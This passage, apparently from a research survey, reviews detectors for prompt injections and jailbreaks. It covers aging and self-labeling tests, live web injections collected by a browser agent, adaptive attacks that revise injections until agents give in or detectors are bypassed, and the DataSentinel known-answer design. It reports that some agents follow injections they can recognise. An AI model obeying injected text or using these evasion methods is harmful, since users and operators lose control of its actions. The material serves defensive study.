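The new examples almost eliminated false alarms on the written look-alikes but did not measurably reduce DeBERTa's false alarms on the public ones. DistilBERT's improvement on the public ones was small enough to be chance variation between runs. Combining the two groups would have hidden this difference, because DeBERTa's overall false alarm rate fell from 38.2% to 18.4%.

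Varying the number of examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. That range is too narrow to rule out a benefit from thousands, and all the examples were of the same kind. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless prompts from public conversations, so they can't say whether closer matches would solve the problem.

DeBERTa flagged public look-alikes more often when they were worded like instructions. It flagged 59.1% of those that assigned the model a role, set up an imaginary situation or told it to run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. The rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from chatbot conversations, a source not used in its harmless training data, but 18.3% and 4.7% of those from the two collections that had provided some of that data in reworded form.

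Training on closely matched examples can work very well. Hashmi and colleagues reduced a detector's false alarms on NotInject from 65.2% to 0.6% by training it on other NotInject sentences, and the detector's F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. But the training and test sentences came from the same generator, so this result is similar to Shire and Kim's success with the written look-alikes.

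Kale and Vishwanath found that some of the benefit carries over to text unlike the added examples. The harmless notices they added to their probe's training data all had the same attack format. In two other formats, the probe flagged 49% of such notices, compared with 92% without the added examples, a smaller improvement than in the original format. On ordinary requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, false alarms fell from 81% to 33%, although the training data contained no such requests. All these figures are for applications the probe had trained on.

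Over-defense also makes a cascade slower. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs would reach the second check in familiar applications where 1% of outputs contain attacks. At the default threshold, a standard probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, while their probe sent 74,000. At one second per check, checking them would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with theirs.

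## JailbreaksOverTime: detectors tested on later attacks

Fomin tested detectors on datasets left out of training, but the attacks in those datasets weren't necessarily newer than the training attacks. An operator also needs to know how many attacks a detector will miss months after installing it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with jailbreaks from 2023. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on one month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A copy that retrained every week on its own labels missed only 0.3%.

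### Why most datasets can't show aging

To test how a detector's performance changes over time, a researcher needs to know when each attack appeared, so that every training example is older than every test example. Most attack collections have no dates. If a researcher splits such a collection at random, the detector may train on later attacks and be tested on earlier ones, which can't happen in real use. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a single snapshot can't show change over time, however it is split.

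Recent studies still have this problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested four classifiers under a "temporal" condition, in which a stream of harmless prompts switches to public jailbreaks at a chosen point. Leong acknowledges that this isn't a chronological split.

### How the jailbreaks got their dates

The benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are templates that work with many harmful requests, and each fits in a single message.

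About 3,000 of them come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 suitable templates. The copies recorded votes but not how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated its use:

1. They took the day on which a template received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against) as the day it appeared.
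2. They estimated the votes on days between archived copies by drawing a straight line between the known counts.
3. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they imitated a novice, who picks templates in proportion to their total votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who picks them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising.
4. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

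Suppose template A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while template B has 100 and gains nine. The novice picks A 75% of the time and the experienced user 10%, so A makes up 42.5% of that day's draws on average.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Many of its labels were wrong, so Piet and colleagues filtered and relabeled it, largely by hand. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, from which the researchers removed 54 jailbreaks.

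Most of the jailbreak dates therefore reflect a template's popularity on one website, not a recorded attack. The simulated jailbreaks also reuse each template about 40 times on average, with different requests. A detector that learns a template in the first month may be tested on it again in the ninth, which makes the later test easier. But a popular template that the detector doesn't recognize can add dozens of misses at once. Random splits can also put similar prompts in both the training and test sets. In Akhi's split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

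### Frozen and retrained detectors

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta language model with 3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2. They trained it on the first month of data with human labels, then compared three ways of using it:

- **Frozen:** the detector never changes.
- **Human labels:** each week, people label all the new prompts, and the detector retrains on everything so far.
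- **Own labels:** each week, the detector labels the new prompts itself. It then retrains on everything so far as if those labels were correct.

The retrained detectors always faced the next week's prompts before training on them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version missed.

| Detector | All later months, 1% FPR | All later months, 0.1% FPR | Last month, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
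| Frozen | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | Not given |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector once a month on its own labels gave the same 0.3% miss rate in the last month. If the prompts were spread evenly over time, this detector needed about 2,400 human-labeled prompts, while the version that used human labels throughout needed almost 10 times as many.

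The size of the aging effect is uncertain. The frozen detector's results for all later months had a margin of two percentage points over ten training runs, and the figures for the last month come from one run. That month probably had around 400 jailbreaks and 2,000 harmless queries, so a 5.5% miss rate means about 22 missed jailbreaks and a 0.1% FPR means about two false alarms.

Detectors lost much less performance with age in JailbreaksOverTime than they did on unfamiliar datasets in Fomin's tests, probably in part because the same templates kept reappearing. The choice of detector mattered more than its age. Meta's first Prompt Guard, which Piet and colleagues did not retrain, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate.

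### Why self-labeling works for gradual change

Suppose a detector learns to recognize a role-play jailbreak in March. In April, people change a few sentences, but the detector still labels the prompt an attack because it is similar enough to the March version. Retraining then teaches the detector the April wording, which helps it recognize the May version. A detector that wasn't retrained after March would have to recognize the May version from the March wording alone.

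Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) showed this with school portraits in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They trained a classifier to label students' gender in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was right 98% of the time on other photographs from those years, but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later photographs raised its accuracy on them to 77%. When it instead worked through the intervening years in order, labeling and retraining at each step, it reached 84%.

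They also proved a limit on how fast errors can grow in a linear classifier. The classifier must keep a margin between most examples and its decision boundary, and the examples must move by less than that margin at each step. If they move by a fraction *f* of the margin, one round of self-training can multiply the classifier's loss by at most

β = 2 ÷ (1 − *f*)

plus some smaller error terms. If *f* is 0.5, β is 4. A loss of 0.001 could then grow to 0.004 after one step and exceed 1, the highest possible value, after five. Weekly retraining over nine months takes about 39 steps, so this proof can't guarantee the low miss rate that Piet and colleagues found. It does explain why the starting detector has to be accurate and each change has to be small.

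### Less data, longer gaps and smaller models

Self-labeling was much less effective when Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human labels. This table gives miss rates at a 0.3% FPR, because the self-labeling detector couldn't reach 0.1%.

| Initial labels | Retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
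| One week | Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A frozen detector trained on the same single week also missed 4.5%, so self-labeling every two months did not help. At a 1% FPR, self-labeling raised the miss rate from the frozen detector's 2.0% to between 2.5% and 3.7%.

To save computation, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector each week on only the half of the data it classified with the least confidence. With a full month of initial labels, this detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than it missed without retraining.

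Smaller models benefited much less from their own labels. At the same 1% FPR, TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main detector, missed 6.5% of attacks when frozen, 5.4% with its own labels and only 0.3% with human labels. Prompt Guard 2 is more than ten times smaller than TinyLlama, so a detector small enough to respond quickly may not be able to keep itself up to date this way. JailbreaksOverTime does not test self-labeling on a model that small or report how long any of its detectors took to run.

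### When a new kind of attack appears

Self-labeling can fail completely if the detector misses a new kind of attack. It labels the attack harmless, and training on that label teaches it to let similar attacks through. Keeping only high-confidence labels may not help, because Biswas found that detectors often give missed attacks scores near zero. The operator may not notice the failure because, as Leong points out, a classifier whose accuracy has dropped gives no error signal until someone supplies the correct labels.

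A new kind of attack can be an abrupt change even if it is rare at first. Kumar and colleagues mixed in more and more images from the final period, without the intermediate ones. Self-training did not help, because each new image was still just as different from the old ones. An attack method that grows from 1% to 2% of jailbreaks in a week may cause the same problem.

Piet and colleagues tested their self-labeling detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods for generating jailbreaks that don't appear in the benchmark. The detector caught 12% of the GCG jailbreaks and 9% of the AutoDAN ones. It might do even worse against an attacker who corrupted its labels, but the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

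### Testing what a prompt does to a model

Their second method, active monitoring, looks for prompts that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. It needs no training on labeled attacks:

1. A moderation service checks the model's response to each prompt. Only prompts that produced a harmful response continue.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful request. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
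3. The system combines the possible jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and gives them to a small language model.
4. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting the types of harm a prompt produces helps separate a reusable jailbreak from a prompt written for one purpose. A long violent story may produce violent responses whatever request follows it, but violence is only one type of harm.

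On the 2023 benchmark, active monitoring caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that produced harmful responses, at a 1% false positive rate. It did worse than the self-labeling detector on that benchmark but much better on the two new methods.

| | Self-labeling detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, all attempts caught | 12% | 59% |
| GCG, successful attempts caught | 14% | 79% |
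| AutoDAN, all attempts caught | 9% | 40% |
| AutoDAN, successful attempts caught | 10% | 51% |

Active monitoring is too slow to screen prompts in real time, because it waits for the model's response and then generates up to ten more. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for human analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data.

Using it automatically alongside the detector helped little. Recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the FPR rose from 1% to 1.1%. On a dataset of this size, the combination would catch about four more jailbreaks and raise about 20 more false alarms. The method would also miss any injection that doesn't lead to a harmful response.

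### Tests on attacks from 2026

The benchmark covers jailbreaks that people wrote for 2023 chatbots, so its miss rates don't apply to injections against today's agents. No one appears to have repeated the month-by-month comparison on newer attacks. It is now possible for injections, because *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a date for each injection it found on live websites.

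*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using jailbreaks and harmful requests. The team followed a detector that Sangfor, a security company that employs some of them, deployed on March 30, 2026. Over the next three months, they looked for threats that had got past it. For each one, they used language models to write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless, and retrained the detector. The table gives F1 on six of these threats, in the order the team added them.

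| New threat | March version | Version before this threat's update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

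The March version's low scores exaggerate the effect of age because the team chose threats that had already got past it. The middle column shows how much earlier updates helped with the next threat. Five updates raised F1 on requests written in mathematical symbols from 0.58 to 0.69, and the sixth, which targeted those requests, raised it to 0.97. Earlier updates therefore gave the detector only limited protection against attacks it had not yet trained on.

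Not all the errors were missed attacks. On role-play, the March version caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. Ming and colleagues still have people confirm each new threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data. The process worked for 14 of 15 threats but failed on an attack in a language with little available text, for which the models wrote poor training examples.

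Discovering new threats automatically is difficult. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that updates when prompts look unfamiliar. In tests by Ming and colleagues, the detector never updated for either kind of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. Its F1 on misinformation about territory was only 0.19.

Another approach looks for unfamiliar attacks in a series of prompts instead of judging each one separately. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the protected model's activations to measure how far each prompt lies from every known family of attacks. The method averages the evidence over the latest ten prompts and raises an alarm if no single family explains them well for three steps in a row. It then sends all later prompts for stricter review.

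This method detected 45.8% of new attack sources, and a version that used the entire history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to Prompt Guard 2 or another detector caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. An operator could use such an alarm to decide when to stop self-labeling and ask people for labels. But the method assumes a stream of attacks, so in real traffic the operator would first have to separate attacks from a much larger number of harmless prompts.

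## BrowseSafe++: injections found on live websites

Researchers or contestants wrote most of the injections in the earlier tests. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet, has a browser agent that sometimes comes across real injections while reading webpages for users. Chen and colleagues, from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, collected such pages for just over a year and used them to build BrowseSafe++, a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair consists of a page with an indirect injection and the same page without it.

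The agent encountered 32,187 of these injections on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 come from *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Perplexity benchmark with artificial attacks.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on about three quarters of the pairs. On the rest, it had a higher F1 than any of the 16 models they compared it with, and it cost about a hundredth as much as the cheapest of the frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. It was much less effective against attacks that a program kept revising.

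### From a million suspicious pages to 38,675 pairs

The team built the benchmark in seven steps:

1. An existing classifier, itself a language model, and 25 text patterns searched the pages the agent had read. The team kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the classifier flagged and up to 3,000 pattern matches a day, or 1,152,315 pages in total.
2. They removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957 pages, and masked personal information.
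3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. A page stayed if at least four of the six votes found an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, stayed.
4. A language model rewrote everything around the injection, replacing real names, brands and prose with invented ones. Another model checked each page, and people inspected about a tenth of them.
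5. The team put the unchanged injection into the rewritten page and kept a copy without it as the clean twin.
6. They converted both pages into several formats and checked that the injection appeared in all of them. If it did not, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again.
7. They discarded pairs with broken layouts, leftover private information or no recorded date.

The third step shows that few of the classifier's flags are correct on real traffic. Even if the classifier had flagged every page that survived the vote, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right.

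The same steps limit which attacks are in the benchmark. An injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed never became a candidate. The vote also removed any injection that only one of the three models recognized, because one model's two votes were not enough to keep it. BrowseSafe++ therefore consists of attacks that existing tools can find, and a detector's recall may be much higher on it than on all the injections on the web. GPT-5.5 also has an advantage as a detector because it helped choose the attacks.

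The classifier or the patterns flagged more than a million pages that then failed the vote. Most were presumably harmless and would have been a good test of over-defense. The benchmark uses none of them as clean pages, because each of its clean pages is paired with an attacked one. The false positive rates below could therefore be too high for ordinary pages and too low for harmless pages that resemble attacks.

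### Why each attacked page has a clean twin

Twins make it harder for a detector to rely on a text's source instead of recognizing the attack, which is the problem Fomin studied. Both pages have the same subject, layout and harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text. A detector that flags forum pages because many attacks appear on forums will flag both forum twins and be wrong about the one without an attack.

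Chen and colleagues also used the twins in training. BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Both started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2. In training, the text detector reads a passage around the injection and the matching passage from the clean twin. It gives each a raw score, *a* for the attacked page and *c* for the clean one. The loss for the pair is

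L = ½ × [ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ln(1 + e^c)] + λ × ln(1 + e^(m − a + c))

The part in square brackets is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when *a* is high and *c* is low. The last term is small when the attacked page outscores its twin by clearly more than the margin *m*. The text detector uses *m* = 0.5, and the last term's weight, λ, is 0.75. This table shows the loss for three invented pairs of scores.

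| Attacked page | Clean twin | Cross-entropy part | Pair part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.02 | 0.73 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.42 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Lowering both scores from 4 to 0 reduces the cross-entropy but leaves the pair part at 0.73, because the difference between the scores is still zero. Anything the twins share, such as their subject, can't reduce the pair part, so the detector has to respond to the injected passage to reduce it.

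It is unclear how much the pair part of the loss contributes. The cross-entropy part already penalizes a detector that scores both twins alike, and Chen and colleagues give no result for a detector trained on the same twins without the pair part.

Twins also can't prevent every shortcut. The injection is the only difference between them, so a detector can use anything that accompanies it as a clue. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, usually because it is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to flag English passages on non-English pages, because the clean twin has no harmless English passage in the same place. Kale and Vishwanath reduced this kind of error by also training on harmless notices formatted like attacks.

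### The small detector against large prompted models

Chen and colleagues tested the text detector and the 16 other models, all but one of which are general-purpose language models used as judges, on 9,175 pairs. Each page came in three text formats: HTML (the page's source code), Markdown (plain text with light formatting) and the accessibility tree (a simplified outline of the page for screen readers). The table shows the detector and six of the judges.

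| Detector | F1, HTML | FPR, HTML | F1, Markdown | FPR, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | FPR, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 | 1.4% | 0.933 | 7.4% | 0.930 | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 14.3% | 0.913 | 15.1% | 0.916 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 21.0% | 0.890 | 21.2% | 0.897 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 | 22.7% | 0.901 | 19.2% | 0.907 | 17.5% |
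| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 25.3% | 0.895 | 21.0% | 0.874 | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 4.0% | 0.849 | 3.8% | 0.844 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 1.4% | 0.262 | 6.5% | 0.234 | 4.7% |

The detector leads because it raises fewer false alarms, though it sometimes catches fewer attacks. The published accuracy figures imply that on Markdown it caught about 94% of attacks, compared with 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5 caught about 99% of attacks on HTML but flagged a quarter of the clean pages.

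Some of those false alarms probably come from the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 had helped confirm that these pages were clean when the team built the benchmark, yet it flagged 21% to 28% of them with the detection prompt. The judges also had to answer yes or no, so an operator could not adjust a threshold to reduce their false alarms.

BrowseSafe-Guard has an adjustable threshold. At a stricter setting, its FPR was about 1% in all three formats, and it missed about 3% of attacks in HTML but one in six in Markdown and the accessibility tree. If errors were independent, a harmless 20-page task would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at this setting, compared with 79% at the standard setting on Markdown.

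The comparison also favors the detector, which was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the judges received only a general prompt. The comparison doesn't include Prompt Guard 2 or any other small injection detector. On the older *BrowseSafe* benchmark, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 22% of attacks, while a detector trained on that benchmark's data caught 84%. Its developers expected most of the models they tested to do as well or better after the same training. The training data may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

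Refusals are another problem with using a frontier model as a judge. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 25% to 30% of pages. On HTML it refused 42% of attacked pages and 18% of clean ones, so a refusal is weak evidence of an attack. Counting each refusal as a flag would raise the model's false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

### Delay and cost per page

On one GPU, the text detector takes 213 milliseconds for an HTML page, 144 for an accessibility tree and 81 for Markdown. The differences are probably due to length, because the detector splits each page into overlapping 512-token windows, scores them all and uses the highest score. The screenshot detector takes a median of 181 milliseconds.

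Large judges can be far slower. In the original BrowseSafe tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page and GPT-5 took about two. Perplexity's first detector, which had 30 billion parameters but used only 3 billion for each token, took less than a second. *BrowseSafe* also describes running the detector while the agent's own model plans its next step, so users may hardly notice a 0.2-second delay.

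Screening 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 with the new detector on a rented GPU, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 with the frontier models, which is 105 to 1,000 times as much. The $0.18 covers only the time the GPU spends processing pages, and implies a rate of about $3 an hour if each HTML page takes 213 milliseconds. An operator who screens 10,000 pages a day would use the GPU for about 35 minutes. Renting it all day would raise the cost to about $7.30 per 1,000 pages, still less than half the price of the cheapest frontier model.

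### How the page format changes the results

Agents read pages in different formats, and a detector that does well on one may do worse on another. For example, GPT-5.5 had a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but a lower F1 on Markdown and the accessibility tree. In Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that try to change the agent's role or preferences or that advertise a tool it could use, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions.

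These differences don't come from missing text, because the team moved or discarded injections that did not survive conversion. In real use, converting a page may also delete an injection, an effect the benchmark can't measure.

BrowseSafe-Guard depends on the format more than the best judges do. Its F1 fell by five points outside HTML, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. HTML contains clues that the other formats lack, such as whether text is hidden from human readers. The detector may also have learned traces of how the team inserted injections into the code, which would not help it on a real page. Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

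Checking several formats catches more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, caught 73.7% in its best format and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted. But a false alarm in any format also counts, so its combined false positive rate must be at least 35%, its rate on the accessibility tree alone. The operator also has to run three checks instead of one.

Screenshots were much harder for some models. The screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 0.933 with a 6.1% FPR. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the best of the four judges tested on screenshots, with an F1 of 0.787 and a 28.1% FPR. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.784 on its best text format to 0.375 on screenshots.

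### Models that recognize an injection and follow it anyway

An agent can follow an injection even when it is able to recognize it, so it may still need a separate detector. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models the user's task and the attacked page, then compared each model's behavior with its answer as a judge. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it.

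Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures overstate the harm because the team counted any move toward the injected instruction, even a partial or unsuccessful one. They still suggest that a model performing another task often fails to resist injections it can detect when detection is its only task.

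### New combinations of attacks each quarter

Each production injection has a date and labels for its type (how it tries to persuade the agent), placement on the page and goal. Chen and colleagues counted how many combinations of the three labels appeared for the first time in each quarter. The rate per 1,000 injections in this table is calculated from their counts.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New per 1,000 injections | Total so far |
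|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 | 481 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 | 523 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 | 595 |
| July to September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 | 614 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying, and 133 combinations of type, placement and goal did appear for the first time in 2026. But new combinations became rarer relative to the number of injections, and the rise in their number in the second quarter of 2026 was only proportional to the larger sample. A new combination can also consist of a type, a placement and a goal that had each appeared before. However, the labels come from a fixed list, so the count can miss a new kind of attack that an annotator fits into an old category.

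The mix also changed, as attempts to give the agent a new role grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the last period.

An earlier experiment suggests that unfamiliar placements hurt detection most. *BrowseSafe* trained copies of its detector, each with certain attack types, placements or websites left out of the training data. F1 was 0.905 on an ordinary split, 0.863 on unfamiliar attack types and 0.788 on unfamiliar placements. It was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, so new sites were not a problem. Those attacks were artificial, and nobody has published the same test for BrowseSafe-Guard.

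### The test set is not a later period

A researcher could use the dates to train a detector on injections from 2025 and test it on those from 2026. Chen and colleagues point this out but do not report such a test. They assign 29,500 pairs to training and 9,175 to testing without explaining how they chose them. The split does not seem to be by date, because attempts to change the agent's role make up 26% of the test pairs and 25% of the whole benchmark, and a test set from the most recent months should contain a clearly larger share.

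The F1 of 0.983 therefore applies to attacks from the same period as the training data. It doesn't show how the detector would perform on later attacks, or whether it would need the regular retraining that helped in JailbreaksOverTime.

### Attacks without explicit instructions

In BrowseSafe++, 96% of the injections are explicit commands. Attackers may write that way because explicit commands are enough to mislead many current agents. But the collection process also favored commands, since the text patterns matched known cues and the vote required an instruction.

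*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tests detectors on web attacks, including some that contain no explicit instruction. These include image captions with misleading statements and labels on planted form fields that invite the agent to enter personal data. The dataset contains 991 malicious passages from five published attacks, 390 of them without explicit instructions, and 2,707 harmless passages. This table shows recall on three of the groups of malicious passages.

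| Detector | Form fields, explicit instructions | Form fields, none | Captions, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 91.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 100% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Any of five detectors | 100% | 0% | 8.3% |

Combining detectors did not help, because none of the five recognized the form-field attacks that contained no instructions. PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36% when Liu and colleagues reworded a set of planted forum posts and code-project issues to remove the explicit instructions.

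Explicit instructions could also go undetected. The five detectors together caught only 1.4% of the text in malicious pop-ups, although GPT-4o recognized 75% of the same pop-ups in screenshots. An embedding classifier trained on one type of web attack, the planted posts and issues, caught 90% of other attacks of that type but none of the other types.

False alarms add up across the comments and issues on a page, as they do across the windows of a long document. The five detectors together flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. Pages contain 6.7 of these on average, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would get at least one flag if errors were independent.

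### Adaptive attacks on agents with no detector

Attackers can also revise an injection that fails. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on seven agents without a separate detector, using the same 1,024 tasks for each. They first tried the original injection. If it failed, a program revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total.

| Agent | Success of the original injection | Success within 64 attempts | Success when the goal was to change something |
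|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column, also for 64 attempts, covers attacks meant to alter files, messages or settings. The other attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer and succeeded more often against every agent. Claude Sonnet 5 did best here even though it often followed injections in the earlier test, probably because an attack now counted as successful only if it achieved its full goal.

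The original injections rarely worked on any of the seven agents, so a test that only replays attacks from the web would make them all look safe. However, the revised attacks were developed with unusually good feedback. Someone who plants text on a public page usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds, although they may be able to test it on their own copy of the same agent.

### Adaptive attacks with the detector in place

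A separate test measured how much BrowseSafe-Guard helps, using only one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When BrowseSafe-Guard flagged a Markdown page, it replaced the page with a notice.

| | Agent alone | Agent with BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
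| Success within 64 attempts, goal of changing something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but its protection weakened as the number of attempts grew. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages the detector had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though it blocked the page, in some cases because the attack's goal was to disrupt the user's task. The detector also made the agent fail more harmless tasks, because it flagged 6.9% of the clean pages.

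Perplexity's first detector had similar trouble with deliberate evasion. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that researchers at Lasso reached a 36% bypass rate within hours.

Users may not notice when such an attack works. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, 194 successful attacks changed something, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task.

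## DataSentinel: a detector trained against an adapting attacker

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on existing injections and became less effective once a program began revising them. In 2025, DataSentinel instead included such a program in the training, which alternated between searching for injections that the detector missed and retraining the detector on them. The detector did very well in the paper's own tests, even against most attacks tailored to it, but later researchers measured much higher error rates.

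### Asking a model to repeat a secret key

DataSentinel builds on an older method, known-answer detection. The detector asks a language model to repeat a random string, the secret key, and ignore the untrusted text that follows. The detector passes the text if the model returns the key. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags the text.

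Suppose the key is seven random letters and the text is a sentence from a film review. The model should return the seven letters. If someone has added a request to say whether a second review is positive or negative, a model that follows it will answer "positive" or "negative" and leave out the key. The detector has then found an instruction in text that should contain only data, even though the request is harmless.

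The test runs on a separate model from the one that serves the user, and nothing acts on the test model's output. PISanitizer uses a helper model similarly, but examines that model's attention instead of its output.

Each check requires an extra model call. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, which took about 1.6 seconds per text on an older workstation GPU. The main model took 15.3 seconds per task, so the check added about 10%. A 1-billion-parameter version took 0.7 seconds and was almost as accurate. With a faster main model, the check would be a much larger share of the wait.

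An ordinary model is not ideal for this job because it sometimes loses the key when there is no injection and sometimes ignores an injection. A model trained to ignore injections is even worse. Liu and colleagues tested two such models from other researchers. Neither raised a false alarm, but they missed 99% and 95% of injections tailored to the detector.

About one in twenty of the missed injections took over the same model when it performed its real task, even though it had ignored them during the check. This can happen because whether a model follows an instruction depends partly on the other instructions it has received.

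### Training as a minimax problem

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to mislead. They wrote the training as a minimax problem, in which one side tries to make a quantity as large as possible and the other tries to keep that maximum small. Here the first side is a simulated attacker and the second is the detector. The attacker's score for an injected text *x* is

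A(x) = −ℓ(k, g(d, x)) − α × ℓ(y, f(s, x))

and the full objective is

min over g of { mean of [max over x of A(x)] + β × mean of ℓ(k, g(d, c)) }

The symbols have these meanings:

- *g* is the detection model and *f* is the model it protects.
- *k* is the secret key and *d* is the instruction to repeat it.
- *s* is the user's task and *y* is the answer the attacker wants from *f*.
- *c* is a clean text.
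- ℓ is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the stated output.
- α and β set the weight of the terms they multiply. Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

The first mean covers pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and the second covers clean texts. This table gives the attacker's score for three invented injections.

| Chance that g repeats the key | Chance that f gives the attacker's answer | A(x) |
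|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | −4.71 |
| 99% | 1% | −4.62 |
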